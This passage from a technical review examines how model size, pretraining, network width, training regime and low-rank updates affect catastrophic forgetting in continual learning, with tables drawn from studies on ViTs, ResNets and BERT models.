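| Iso-C | 67.6 | 73.0 | 80.9 | −10.3 | −9.9 | −5.5 |
| ODE-M | 67.1 | 70.4 | 81.1 | −9.4 | −9.9 | −10.3 |
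| TSV-M | 58.8 | 63.1 | 70.5 | −31.7 | −28.2 | −23.3 |

MADE-IT forgets more than MINGLE but learns new tasks much better. Its intake shortfalls are 4.8, 5.7 and 2.3 points from the smallest model to the largest. SAFE-Merge has a similar tradeoff, which depends on the weight it gives to new tasks. In ViT-B/32, raising that weight from 0.1 to 0.8 raises accuracy by about three points but worsens BWT from about −1.6 to −8.0. For ViT-L/14, SAFE-Merge and NUFILT beat lightweight MINGLE without storing any experts.

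Accuracy rises with model size under every method, but MINGLE's flat BWT is not typical. From ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, the fairest size comparison available, BWT improves by more than three standard errors under each of MADE-IT, SAFE-Merge, NUFILT, Iso-C and TSV-M. SAFE-Merge uses identical settings for the two models, so tuning does not explain its result. The share of the fine-tuning gain lost to forgetting also falls, from 25% to 21% under SAFE-Merge, from 21% to 16% under NUFILT and from 9% to 6% under MADE-IT.

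TSV-M is the most direct test of forgetting because it learns new tasks almost completely at every model size, not only in ViT-B/32. Its forgetting falls from 30.1 points in ViT-B/32 to 26.8 in ViT-B/16 and 22.1 in ViT-L/14. Much of that decline occurs because all three models lose most of what they gained from fine-tuning, ending only three to five points above their zero-shot accuracy, and the largest model had gained the least. As a share of the fine-tuning gain, forgetting falls only from 88% to 84% to 79%.

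With ODE-M, ViT-L/14 loses a smaller share of what it learned than ViT-B/16 does, even though its BWT is slightly worse. It loses 39% of the accuracy it gained over zero-shot when the tasks were added, while ViT-B/16 loses 47%. ViT-L/14 also learns far more under this method, with an intake shortfall of 2.6 points against 11.8 for ViT-B/16.

These results change the conclusion from OPCM, where the two models forgot equally at twenty tasks. But all the methods start from the same public fine-tuned copies of the same two pretrained models, so a peculiarity of either model would appear in every row, and the results don't independently confirm one another.

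## Sequential training of small and large pretrained models

The claim that larger models forget less is older than the CLIP merging experiments and comes largely from Ramasesh and colleagues, who fine-tuned pretrained networks of several sizes on one task after another. Their larger networks forgot less, but most of the tasks were closely related and most had separate classifiers. The largest vision transformer in the study was ViT-B, so it did not test the increase to ViT-L that matters in the CLIP results.

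### The models and the forgetting frontier

Ramasesh and colleagues used three vision transformers with 16-pixel patches: ViT-xS (4 layers, 5.7 million parameters), ViT-S (6 layers, 19.6 million) and ViT-B (12 layers, 86.7 million). Because the patch size is constant, comparing these models isolates the effect of size better than comparing the CLIP models, although depth and width still change together. They also used five ResNets with 14.0 to 62.6 million parameters, and pretrained all eight networks on ImageNet-21k.

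Their main experiment splits CIFAR-10 into task A (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer) and task B (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks). Each network trains on A for 500 steps and then on B for another 500, with a new classifier for B. How much of A it forgets depends on the learning rate used for B. With a very low rate, it would hardly learn B but would still score well on backward transfer because it kept A.

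To avoid this problem, they trained on B at several learning rates and repeatedly measured the network's accuracy on both tasks. The "forgetting frontier" is the highest accuracy on B that the network reached at each level of accuracy on A. Suppose the accuracies on A and B are (97, 90), (96, 94), (93, 93) and (90, 97). The third pair is not on the frontier, because the second is better on both tasks. If a larger network has a higher frontier, it can learn B equally well while keeping higher accuracy on A.

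The frontier shows the best compromises in hindsight. Someone who no longer had images from task A could not tell when to stop training on task B. A higher frontier also doesn't prove that a network forgets less, since the network may have learned task A better before training on task B.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

While learning task B, ViT-xS lost about 6.5 points on task A and ViT-B lost less than half a point. For comparison, Ramasesh and colleagues cite earlier work in which a ResNet-18 lost almost 40 points on the same kind of sequence, or 5 points when it also trained on stored examples from the old task.

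They also measured accuracy on task A with the pretrained network frozen and only a new classifier trained. This baseline helps check whether the larger model forgot less only because fine-tuning had improved its accuracy less.

| Accuracy on task A, % | ViT-xS | ViT-S | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network, new classifier | 76.8 | 79.1 | 94.9 |
| After full fine-tuning | 95.3 | 98.6 | 99.4 |
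| Gain from fine-tuning the network | 18.5 | 19.5 | 4.5 |

ViT-B had much less to lose than ViT-xS, but the size effect remains after adjusting for this: ViT-xS lost about 35% of its gain, and ViT-B lost at most 11%. On these figures, ViT-B finishes about ten points ahead of ViT-xS on task A, and about six of those points come from less forgetting. In the CLIP models merged with OPCM, most of the larger model's advantage came instead from learning the tasks better initially.

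Forgetting also stayed low over a longer sequence. Ramasesh and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 alphabetically into ten tasks of ten classes and trained ViT-B on each for 200 steps. The model lost 1.8 points per task on average and 2.9 at most. In pairwise comparisons of the tasks, larger networks again had better frontiers, though the pattern was less clear than with only two tasks.

Forgetting depended on pretraining as well as model size. The frontier of ViT-S improved steadily with more pretraining. With its pretraining data cut to a sixteenth of ImageNet-21k, about the size of the smaller ImageNet, ViT-S still lost only about 3 points on task A. Fine-tuning on A for ten times longer than necessary did not increase forgetting in either ViT-B or ResNet-101.

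### Power laws on six other datasets

Ramasesh and colleagues then split six other datasets into two tasks each. For every network, they took the lowest average error on the two tasks that it reached at any point, and fitted a power law,

error = c × N^b,

where N is the number of parameters and c and b are constants. A more negative exponent b means that error falls faster with size. The table gives the exponents alongside the accuracy of ViT-S with a frozen and a fully fine-tuned network.

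| Dataset | Exponent, ViTs | Exponent, ResNets | ViT-S frozen, % | ViT-S fine-tuned, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | −0.99 | −1.53 | 97.9 | 98.4 |
| Pets | −0.70 | −0.89 | 89.2 | 91.0 |
| Birds | −0.40 | −0.62 | 80.5 | 85.2 |
| Cars | −0.40 | −0.47 | 47.6 | 72.4 |
| Clipart | −0.38 | −0.62 | 31.0 | 80.6 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | −0.31 | −1.06 | 31.2 | 92.3 |

Doubling the number of parameters halves the error with an exponent of −0.99, but reduces it by only 19% with an exponent of −0.31. Even with the weaker exponent, ViT-B would make 57% fewer errors than ViT-xS, because it has 15 times as many parameters. However, each ViT exponent comes from only three models, which is too few to show whether the relation is a power law or whether it would continue to ViT-L.

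These exponents also depend on how well each model learns the tasks, not only on how much it forgets. Suppose a small model reaches 90% accuracy on both tasks and later loses 3 points on the first, for an average error of 11.5%. A larger model that reaches 95% on both and also loses 3 points on the first has an average error of 6.5%. The larger model's error is a little over half the small model's, although both forgot the same amount.

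Among the ViTs, the error falls fastest on flowers and pets, where fine-tuning the network helps ViT-S least, so the exponents for those tasks may mostly reflect better pretrained features. The ResNets do not follow this pattern, since their second-steepest exponent is for house numbers. On CIFAR-10 the exponent is close to −1. Ramasesh and colleagues note that an existing theory predicts this value for networks with far more parameters than training examples. But that theory concerns ordinary test error, with no second task to cause forgetting.

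### Networks with and without pretraining

To test whether the benefit of pretraining is simply higher accuracy on the first task, Ramasesh and colleagues stopped fine-tuning pretrained ResNets early, so that their accuracy on task A matched that of ResNets trained from random weights, which needed 15,000 steps per task. The ResNets trained from random weights still lost much more accuracy on task A when they were trained on task B.

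Model size made no clear difference without pretraining. ResNets that were not pretrained had nearly the same frontiers from 14.0 to 62.6 million parameters, whereas the frontiers of pretrained ResNets improved with size. The result without pretraining may not hold for every kind of network, as *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* reports less forgetting in larger robot policies even without pretraining.

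The same control was impractical for vision transformers because they learn poorly from small datasets. Without pretraining, ViT-S could not get above 75% accuracy on five classes of CIFAR-10, compared with more than 98% after pretraining. So there is no matched-accuracy evidence for vision transformers, the architecture that CLIP uses here.

Even when matched for accuracy, pretrained and untrained networks differ in how much task-specific learning they have to lose. A pretrained ResNet-101 scores 93.7% on task A with its features frozen, so when fine-tuning is stopped early, most of the network's accuracy may come from general features that are also useful for task B. An untrained network has to learn all its features from task A. The control therefore shows that the pretrained networks' better retention is not just a result of higher accuracy, but it does not remove this difference. It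 also did not equalise accuracy between small and large pretrained networks.

### Overlap between the features of different classes

Ramasesh and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks forget less because they represent different classes in more separate directions. They measure this with "trace overlap", which Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2021), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, had introduced. Let a and a′ be the feature vectors of any two images from task A, and b and b′ those of any two images from task B. Then

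overlap = Σ(a·b)² / √[Σ(a·a′)² × Σ(b·b′)²],

where each sum runs over all pairs of images. The overlap is 0 if every feature vector from A is orthogonal to every one from B, and 1 if the two sets of vectors are the same. With a single image per task and features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the inner product is 0.6 and the overlap is 0.36.

The reason to expect a link with forgetting comes from a simplified model in which the features stay frozen during task B and both tasks share one classifier. One training step on B changes the classifier's output for an old image x by

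−η × Σ [(features of x · features of x′) × slope of the loss at x′],

where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over the new images x′. With one new image, a learning rate of 0.1 and a slope of −0.8, an inner product of 0.5 changes the old output by 0.04. An inner product of 0.05 changes it by only 0.004. If the features are orthogonal, the old output does not change at all.

Ramasesh and colleagues measured the overlap between CIFAR-10 classes from different tasks after training on task A. The average overlap was 0.907 in a ResNet-101 without pretraining and 0.466 in a pretrained one. Overlap fell as model size increased in both pretrained ResNets and pretrained ViTs. In ResNets without pretraining, neither overlap nor forgetting showed a clear trend with size.

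The two trends match well, but they are correlations across a handful of networks, and pretraining and size also change other things, such as accuracy and the flatness of the loss. An overlap of 0.466 is still far from orthogonal. The simplified model also does not fit the main experiment, which uses separate classifiers. If the features were frozen there, training on B could not affect A at all, so the forgetting must come from changes in the features.

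Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu provide somewhat stronger evidence from an intervention. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes from cars and then deer from dogs. Adding a class of miscellaneous "other" images to the first task reduced both the overlap between the tasks and forgetting. Changing the overlap can therefore plausibly change forgetting, although the extra class also changed the first task itself.

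A network can retain an old task even when overlap is high. In the simplified model, the change in the old outputs also depends on the slope of the new task's loss. If the new task is so similar to the old one that the network already does well on it, the slope is small and the old outputs change little. Forgetting should therefore be worst at intermediate similarity. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu tested this by blending images and labels from the old task into the new one. Performance on the old task fell most when it made up about 10–20% of the blend.

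Ramasesh and colleagues also found that training on stored old examples moved the two tasks' features into more separate directions. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that matter for the old task, reduced forgetting while the tasks continued to share features. They describe the lower overlap in large pretrained networks as a partial explanation for why these networks forget less. This is reasonable, but nobody has shown how much of the size effect the lower overlap accounts for.

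### Similar tasks and diverse tasks

The two halves of CIFAR-10 contain the same kind of photograph, and both include animals and vehicles. ImageNet-21k contains many similar images. A network can keep most of its features when training switches from one half to the other, so the sequence is a mild test of forgetting.

Mehta and colleagues tested more varied sequences with a ResNet-18. They removed 267 classes related to CIFAR-100 from the ImageNet pretraining data, so the network had not seen the classes in its CIFAR tasks. The varied sequence consisted of CIFAR-10, MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN and notMNIST (letters in different typefaces). All results are averages over five task orders.

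| Task sequence | Accuracy when learned, pretrained | Forgetting, pretrained | Forgetting, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 93.4 | 7.1 | 23.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 95.8 | 13.8 | 39.1 |
| Five different datasets | 95.5 | 38.3 | 51.5 |

Forgetting here is the mean accuracy when each task was learned minus the final accuracy, which matches the forgetting term used for the CLIP models. Both sequences had five tasks of ten classes each, and the pretrained network learned the varied tasks about as well as the similar ones. But it forgot more than five times as much on the varied sequence. Pretraining reduced forgetting by 70% on the similar tasks and by a quarter on the varied ones.

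Diversity is probably only part of the reason. The five datasets contain about seven times as many training images as the five CIFAR tasks, and the network made five passes through each, so it also trained longer on the varied tasks. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) found that forgetting of the first task increased when a later task shared fewer classes with it, and also when there was more data.

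Mehta and colleagues base their flatness explanation of pretraining's benefit on the approximation

increase in old loss ≤ ½ × (greatest curvature) × (distance moved)².

However, flatness cannot easily explain the difference between the two sequences. The pretrained network's measured sharpness, where lower values mean flatter solutions, was 0.1 on the five varied datasets and 0.2 on the five similar tasks. Its solutions were therefore at least as flat on the varied datasets, where it forgot far more. The weights must have moved further on those datasets, or in more harmful directions.

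They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that searches for weights where the loss is low and stays low at nearby weights. It cut the pretrained network's forgetting on the five datasets from 38.3 to 25.6 points without reducing accuracy on new tasks. But the measured sharpness stayed at 0.1, so either the measure doesn't capture the relevant kind of flatness or the method helps in some other way.

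The effect of model size may depend on the tasks. Mehta and colleagues fine-tuned the text models DistilBERT (66 million parameters), BERT-base (110 million) and BERT-large (336 million) on two sequences of varied text tasks.

| Text model | Forgetting, 5 tasks | Forgetting, 15 tasks | Accuracy when learned, 15 tasks | Final accuracy, 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 16.7 | 18.8 | 64.4 | 47.0 |
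| BERT-base | 13.6 | 19.2 | 70.8 | 52.9 |
| BERT-large | 10.2 | 23.4 | 75.7 | 53.8 |

The larger models forgot less over five tasks, but the largest forgot most over fifteen. The caption to the paper's chart of these results instead describes less forgetting in larger models on both sequences. On each sequence, the difference in forgetting between the smallest and largest models is only a little over twice its standard error, so neither trend is well established. BERT-large learned the fifteen tasks much better than BERT-base, but its advantage had shrunk to less than a point by the end of the sequence.

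Ramasesh and colleagues also found evidence that retention depends on the tasks. They measured how much accuracy their networks lost on ImageNet-21k itself after fine-tuning on a single dataset.

| Accuracy on ImageNet-21k, % | Before fine-tuning | After CIFAR-10 | After SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-xS | 27.2 | 18.6 | 0.9 |
| ViT-S | 37.0 | 32.2 | 7.8 |
| ViT-B | 47.7 | 43.0 | 30.2 |
| ResNet-200 | 44.6 | 20.8 | 0.3 |

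Fine-tuning on house numbers (SVHN) caused far more forgetting than fine-tuning on everyday objects. Larger vision transformers forgot much less, with ViT-B losing 37% of its original accuracy after SVHN and ViT-xS losing 97%. But even ViT-B lost 17 points after a single new task, compared with less than half a point when it learned the two halves of CIFAR-10 in sequence. Larger models did not always forget less across architectures, since ResNet-200 has three times as many parameters as ViT-S and retained much less.

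### One classifier for all the tasks

Separate classifiers also make retention easier, since training on task B leaves task A's classifier unchanged. Ramasesh and colleagues again found that pretraining and greater model size reduced forgetting in their single-classifier experiment. But the classes in that experiment stay the same from task to task, so the model never has to distinguish new classes from old ones.

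In *SLCA++*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the harder case, where the model is tested on all classes together. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, on ten CIFAR-100 tasks in sequence. Reducing the network's learning rate from that of earlier studies to 0.0001, and using 0.01 for the classifier, raised accuracy on the 100 classes by more than 40 points, to about 89%. Training on all the classes at once gave 93.2%.

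After the ten tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe on all the classes, and it nearly matched joint training. The features were still good enough to separate the classes, but the original classifier had learned each group of classes separately, so its scores could not be compared fairly across groups. Adjusting the classifier afterwards, using the stored average and spread of each class's features, raised accuracy to about 91.5%.

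In the 2022 study, ViT-B lost an average of 1.8 points on the same dataset, also split into ten tasks. The two experiments differ in batch size, training length and how they group classes, so the gap between their results does not precisely measure the effect of the classifier. But a model can forget very little with separate classifiers and still confuse old classes with new ones when it has to choose among them all.

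The CLIP experiments are mild in the same respect, but their tasks are much more varied than those of Ramasesh and colleagues.

### Newer comparisons of vision transformer sizes

Few later studies compare several sizes of vision transformer under sequential fine-tuning. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) covers the widest range, updating CLIP models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on a long series of datasets. It trains every size for the same number of steps. Each batch mixes new images, images from earlier updates and pretraining images in roughly equal parts, so the experiment measures forgetting in models that are substantially protected against it.

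| CLIP model | Parameters, whole model | Gain on the new material, points | Change in zero-shot accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 150 million | 9.0 | −3.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 428 million | 9.4 | +0.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | 986 million | 10.1 | −1.5 |
| ViT-g/14 | 1,367 million | 9.8 | −0.05 |

All three larger models kept more of their zero-shot accuracy than ViT-B/16 and gained slightly more on the new material. Results did not improve steadily beyond ViT-L/14, even though the largest model has more than three times as many parameters. This suggests that models larger than Base lose less of their pretrained ability, but not that every increase in size reduces the loss. The results cannot show whether size affected forgetting of the updates themselves, because the gain on new material combines how well a model learned each update with how much of it the model later lost.

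Among small models, *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that with a method that trains on stored old examples, forgetting on CIFAR-100 is 16.2 points for ViT-Tiny and 13.0 for ViT-Small. Adding the paper's own method reduces forgetting to 12.7 and 8.6 points, respectively, and the larger model still forgets less.

There is less support for a size effect in other kinds of networks and tasks. *The Empirical Impact of Forgetting and Transfer in Continual Visual Odometry* (2024) trained a ResNet-18 and a much larger ResNet-50 to estimate a camera's movement in 72 successive environments, and found no relevant difference in forgetting. In language models, *RL's Razor* (2025) found that larger models had better initial ability but the same trade-off between learning a new task and keeping old ones.

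## Network width, weight movement and forgetting

Ramasesh and colleagues found that larger ResNets forgot less than smaller ones only if they were pretrained. Other experiments on networks without pretraining have given conflicting results on whether width, the number of units in each layer, reduces forgetting. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how far training moves a network from its initial weights. That distance depends on width, but also on training length, learning rate and the scale of the network's output.

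### Two experiments on width

In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022) trained networks of increasing width from random weights, with five passes through each task's data. A two-layer fully connected network learned five tasks made by rotating handwritten digits. A ten-layer WideResNet, a convolutional network with adjustable width, learned CIFAR-100 split into twenty tasks of five classes.

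| Network | Width | Accuracy when learned, % | Forgetting from peak, points | Final accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 32 units | 95.5 | 36.9 | 65.9 |
| Fully connected | 2,048 units | 96.6 | 26.7 | 75.2 |
| WideResNet | standard | 81.1 | 37.3 | 47.1 |
| WideResNet | 8 times standard | 87.5 | 29.4 | 59.7 |

Wider networks forgot less on both sequences. In the fully connected network, about 8 of the 9.3 points gained in final accuracy came from less forgetting. In the WideResNet, the gain of 12.6 points came about equally from less forgetting and from learning each task better.

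Extra depth did not reduce forgetting. A wide 10-layer WideResNet had 29.4 points of forgetting, while a narrower 28-layer one with roughly the same number of parameters (3.6 to 3.7 million) had 36.2.

*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) compared five training passes per task with fifty, or about 100 and 1,000 training steps per task on CIFAR-100 split in the same way. With five passes, wider WideResNets again forgot less, but mainly because they had learned each task less well and had less to forget. With fifty passes, the networks learned the tasks well and forgetting no longer fell with width. Forgetting fell steadily with width only in a two-layer network, whose weights also moved less as width increased. The WideResNets' weights moved a long way at every width tested.

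Poor learning cannot explain the original result, because in those experiments accuracy on newly learned tasks rose with width. The difference may come from tuning, since Mirzadeh and colleagues chose the best training settings for each network, while Wenger and colleagues used one learning rate for all their WideResNets. Longer training still seriously limits the benefit of width. This effect also fits the results of Ramasesh and colleagues, who trained their non-pretrained ResNets for many more steps.

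### Lazy and rich training

In lazy training, a network's internal features barely change. Each weight's effect on the output stays almost constant, so the network behaves like a linear model around its starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) gives how much the output for image x changes per unit change in each weight. In rich training, the features adapt to the task and this approximation fails.

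The same network can train in either way. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), scaling down a network's output promotes feature learning, and scaling it up makes training lazier. A simple output layer with N hidden units shows why:

f = (w₁h₁ + … + w_N h_N) / (γ√N),

where each w is +1 or −1 and γ sets the output scale. Suppose training has to raise f by 1, and all the units contribute equally while the w's stay fixed. Each h must then move by γ/√N.

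Researchers use two main rules for setting γ as width grows. The neural tangent parameterization (NTP) keeps γ at 1, so each unit moves by 1/8 in a layer of 64 units and by 1/64 in a layer of 4,096. Very wide networks therefore become lazy. The maximal update parameterization (µP) sets γ = γ₀√N, so each unit moves by γ₀ at any width. It also multiplies the learning rate by γ₀²N so that the output changes at a similar speed. Training is lazy when γ₀ is near 0 and rich when γ₀ is 1.

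Graldi and colleagues adjust the two rules to coincide at a width of 64 when γ₀ = 1, which in effect makes γ = γ₀√(N/64) in µP. An NTP network with 4,096 units is then identical to a µP network of the same width with γ₀ = 1/8, so widening a network under NTP also lowers its effective γ₀.

### The threshold in γ₀

To separate the effect of width from that of lazy training, Graldi and colleagues trained six-layer ResNets from random weights on Split-CIFAR10, which has five tasks of two classes each. Forgetting relative to peak accuracy fell as the networks became wider under NTP, but not under µP with γ₀ = 1.

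They then varied γ₀ at each width and tracked how much the features of old images changed during later tasks. At low γ₀, the features barely changed, forgetting was low, and extra width reduced it further. Above a threshold, feature change and forgetting both rose sharply, and extra width no longer reduced forgetting. In a smaller experiment with two-layer networks, the wider ones forgot more above the threshold.

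Final accuracy on Split-CIFAR10 was highest at a γ₀ of about 0.1 at every width tested. Networks with a lower γ₀ retained their tasks but had learned them less well, while those with a higher γ₀ learned slightly better but forgot much more. When the networks trained on all ten classes at once, a higher γ₀ and greater width both reduced the error, so the best γ₀ is below 1 because the tasks arrive in sequence.

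This result suggests why width itself can appear to protect against forgetting. Under NTP, increasing the width from 64 to 4,096 units lowers the effective γ₀ from 1 to 0.125, which is close to the best value. A narrower network with a suitably chosen output scale could get some of the same benefit.

The threshold may be sharp partly because the learning rate rises with the square of γ₀. Graldi and colleagues suggest that the rate may become too high in the rich regime. A different learning-rate rule could move the threshold or make it more gradual.

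Their account also helps reconcile the two earlier experiments. When they trained NTP networks for longer, features changed more, forgetting increased and the benefit of width shrank. Adding layers has a similar effect because it increases feature change under both NTP and µP. When they also scaled each layer's contribution by 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, forgetting stayed about the same as depth increased.

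### Similar tasks and the pretraining effect

The best γ₀ depends on how similar the tasks are. Graldi and colleagues made tasks from handwritten digits by shuffling some of the pixels differently for each task. When they shuffled fewer pixels, γ₀ could go higher before forgetting rose, and the best value was closer to 1. Lazier training therefore worked better when the tasks were very different.

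Results on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, depended on the number of classes per task. With five tasks of two classes each, they resembled those on Split-CIFAR10. With five tasks of forty classes each, the best γ₀ was 1, and wider networks forgot less. Features changed a lot during the first task but much less afterwards, apparently because the network had already learned features it could use for the later tasks.

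A network can learn richly at first and then train lazily on later tasks, where greater width reduces forgetting. Graldi and colleagues call this the "pretraining effect". It could explain why Ramasesh and colleagues found that size had an effect only in pretrained ResNets. However, the experiment's forty-class tasks also contained twenty times as many images as its two-class tasks, so more than task similarity changed.

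### How a step on one task changes another

Let x_A be an image from an old task and x_B an image from a new one, and suppose the network has a single output and trains on squared error. One step on x_B with learning rate η changes the output for x_A by approximately

η × K(x_A, x_B) × (target for x_B − output for x_B),

where K(x_A, x_B) = ∇f(x_A) · ∇f(x_B). K is the neural tangent kernel across tasks. It measures how far the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. The formula for frozen features in the previous section is a special case that counts only the classifier's weights.

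Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradients stay fixed at (1, 0) for the old image and (0.6, 0.8) for the new one. Their overlap K is 0.6. The output for the old image is correct at 1, and the output for the new image is 1 too high. A step with η = 0.1 lowers the old output by 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.06. By the time the new output is correct, the old one has fallen by 0.6, to 0.4. If the gradients had the same lengths but an overlap of 0.1, the old output would have fallen by only 0.1.

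The gradients in this example never change, so training is completely lazy, yet the network still forgets. Laziness limits how much the features change, but forgetting also depends on the overlap between tasks. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020) had already used this overlap to analyse forgetting in lazy training.

A hidden layer can create overlap even when two images have no inputs in common. An example is the network f(x) = v(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂), with an old image (1, 0) and a new image (0, 1). After training on the old image, the weights are u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0.5 and v = 1. The old output is correct at 1, and the new output is 0.5 but should be −0.5. The overlap is u₁ × u₂ = 0.5. One training step on the new image with η = 0.1 lowers v to 0.95 and u₂ to 0.4, so the old output falls to 0.95. The step also reduces the overlap to 0.4.

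A linear model with a separate weight for each input would not forget at all here, although it can represent the same functions. Mirzadeh and colleagues use a similar comparison to argue that capacity alone cannot determine forgetting. In their experiments, the gradients of different tasks were closer to orthogonal in wider networks, which should reduce interference. In the CLIP models, the average cosine between task vectors did not fall from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, but task vectors are whole weight updates, so their cosine measures a different kind of overlap from the angle between gradients.

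### Diminishing returns from width

Even where width helps, each increase may add less than the last. Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, derived an upper bound on how far later training can change a feed-forward network's outputs on an old task. With other factors held constant, the bound is proportional to

(number of later tasks) × W^(−β),

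where W is the width and β is a positive number that depends on the data.

The proof assumes that the weights of wider networks move less relative to their size, with β setting how quickly this movement shrinks as width grows. Guha and Lakshman tested this assumption experimentally but did not prove it. They estimated β at 0.311 for rotated handwritten digits and 0.12 for rotated images of clothing. At those values, doubling the width would lower the bound by 19% for the digits and 8% for the clothing. Halving the bound would take about nine times the width for the digits and more than 300 times for the clothing. Forgetting showed similar diminishing returns in their experiments, which used networks with up to 65,536 units per layer.

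The bound doesn't cover transformers, and it is too loose to compare the two larger CLIP models. Increasing the width from that of ViT-B/16 to that of ViT-L/14 would lower the bound by at most 9%, but doubling the number of layers would multiply it by 8,192.

Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, make the role of training length explicit. They analyse a network with one hidden layer of m units that learns a series of artificial tasks, each with two classes of points clustered along directions that no other task uses. With constants and logarithmic factors left out, their bound on forgetting of the training data after K later tasks is

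ηT√K/(d√n) + ηT√K/d² + η²T²K²/√m,

where η is the learning rate, T the number of steps per task, n the number of examples per task and d the number of input dimensions. Width appears only in the last term, so greater width alone cannot bring the bound to zero. Training for ten times as many steps multiplies that term by 100, and cancelling the increase would take 10,000 times the width. This fits the finding that longer training removes the benefit of width, though the theory covers only lazy training.

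More examples per task lower the first term, because the random noise in the examples averages out. In experiments, Taheri and colleagues also found that larger datasets for later tasks could greatly reduce forgetting of earlier tasks. The effect may differ on real datasets if more data also means more training steps.

### Low-rank updates to a pretrained ViT

Limiting the weight update directly is an alternative to widening the network. *An Empirical Analysis of Forgetting in Pre-trained Models with Incremental Low-Rank Updates* (Soutif-Cormerais, Magistri and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet. The model learned to classify cars, flowers, aircraft and birds in turn, with a separate classifier for each task.

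The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which represents the change to a weight matrix as the product BA of two thin matrices. The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. For a 768 by 768 matrix, rank 1 needs 1,536 trainable numbers and rank 32 needs 49,152, a twelfth of the full matrix. After each task, they added the update permanently to the attention matrices, so later updates could interfere with it.

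| What trains | Accuracy when learned, % | Forgetting, points | Final accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers only | 62.4 | 0 | 62.4 |
| Rank 1 | 77.0 | 8.4 | 70.7 |
| Rank 8 | 78.1 | 16.2 | 65.9 |
| Rank 32 | 77.2 | 27.9 | 56.3 |
| Full attention matrices | 60.2 | 63.3 | 12.7 |

The first column is calculated from the other two. The model learned new tasks about equally well from rank 1 to rank 32, so nearly all the difference in final accuracy came from forgetting, and the usual trade-off between learning and retention hardly appeared.

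Training the full matrices made both worse. After training on cars and flowers, the model reached only 30.0% on aircraft, compared with 58.6% when it trained on aircraft directly from the pretrained weights. It had lost pretrained features that it needed for the new task. Forgetting can therefore also reduce how well a model learns a new task, and backward transfer does not count this loss.

The updates probably differed in more than rank. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues used the same learning rate and multiplier on BA at every rank, so higher-rank updates could also be larger. Their learning rate of 0.001 was a hundred times the peak rate in Tang and colleagues' CLIP fine-tuning, which may have contributed to the collapse with full matrices. In a ResNet-50, forgetting rose only from 25.0 points at rank 1 to 26.7 at rank 7, so the effect of rank also depends on the architecture.

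The ViT's forgetting on ImageNet is consistent with gradient overlap. After a rank-32 update on cars, its ImageNet accuracy fell by 7 points, and the class it forgot most was sports cars. Images that resemble those in the new task probably share more of its gradients, so the model's outputs for them change more. But Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues did not measure the gradients, and they found no such pattern in the ResNet-50.

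### Freezing most of the weights

He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*, compare updating every parameter with freezing most of them. They use "update magnitude" mainly to mean how many parameters can change, rather than how far they move. For two tasks in a linear model, they derive conditions under which freezing causes less forgetting. These conditions favour freezing when the tasks need similar parameters.

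In their experiments with ResNets, freezing had modest effects. On twenty tasks of bird species, it reduced forgetting from 40.5 to 36.5 points, but accuracy on newly learned tasks also fell, from 71.6% to 69.2%. Final accuracy rose by only half a point, to 34.9%. On a version of CIFAR-100 with classes shared between tasks, freezing reduced forgetting by 1.6 points. On corrupted bird images, which made the tasks less alike, freezing increased forgetting by 0.8 points.

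This may not contradict Graldi and colleagues' finding that similar tasks tolerate richer training, though it seems to, because freezing limits which weights can change, while γ₀ affects how much the features change across the whole network. A small set of unfrozen weights can still change a lot, and it may not be enough to learn a very different task.

### From small networks to ViT-L/14

None of these studies measured whether ViT-L/14 trains more lazily than ViT-B/16 during fine-tuning, so the claim that it does is an inference. Width alone supports this inference weakly, because ViT-L/14 is only a third wider, which would reduce each unit's movement by 13% under NTP. ViT-L/14 also has twice as many layers, which could increase feature change.

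*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes work showing that how lazily a network trains also depends on the scale of its initial weights, both overall and relative to other layers. In fine-tuning, those weights come from pretraining, so a rule for random initial weights may not apply.

Extending the pretraining effect to the twenty CLIP tasks is also an inference. Pretrained features may work for everyday objects but need to change substantially for handwritten Japanese characters. The small-network results suggest that such different tasks need lazier training to avoid forgetting, but they don't suggest that a pretrained model will automatically train that way.

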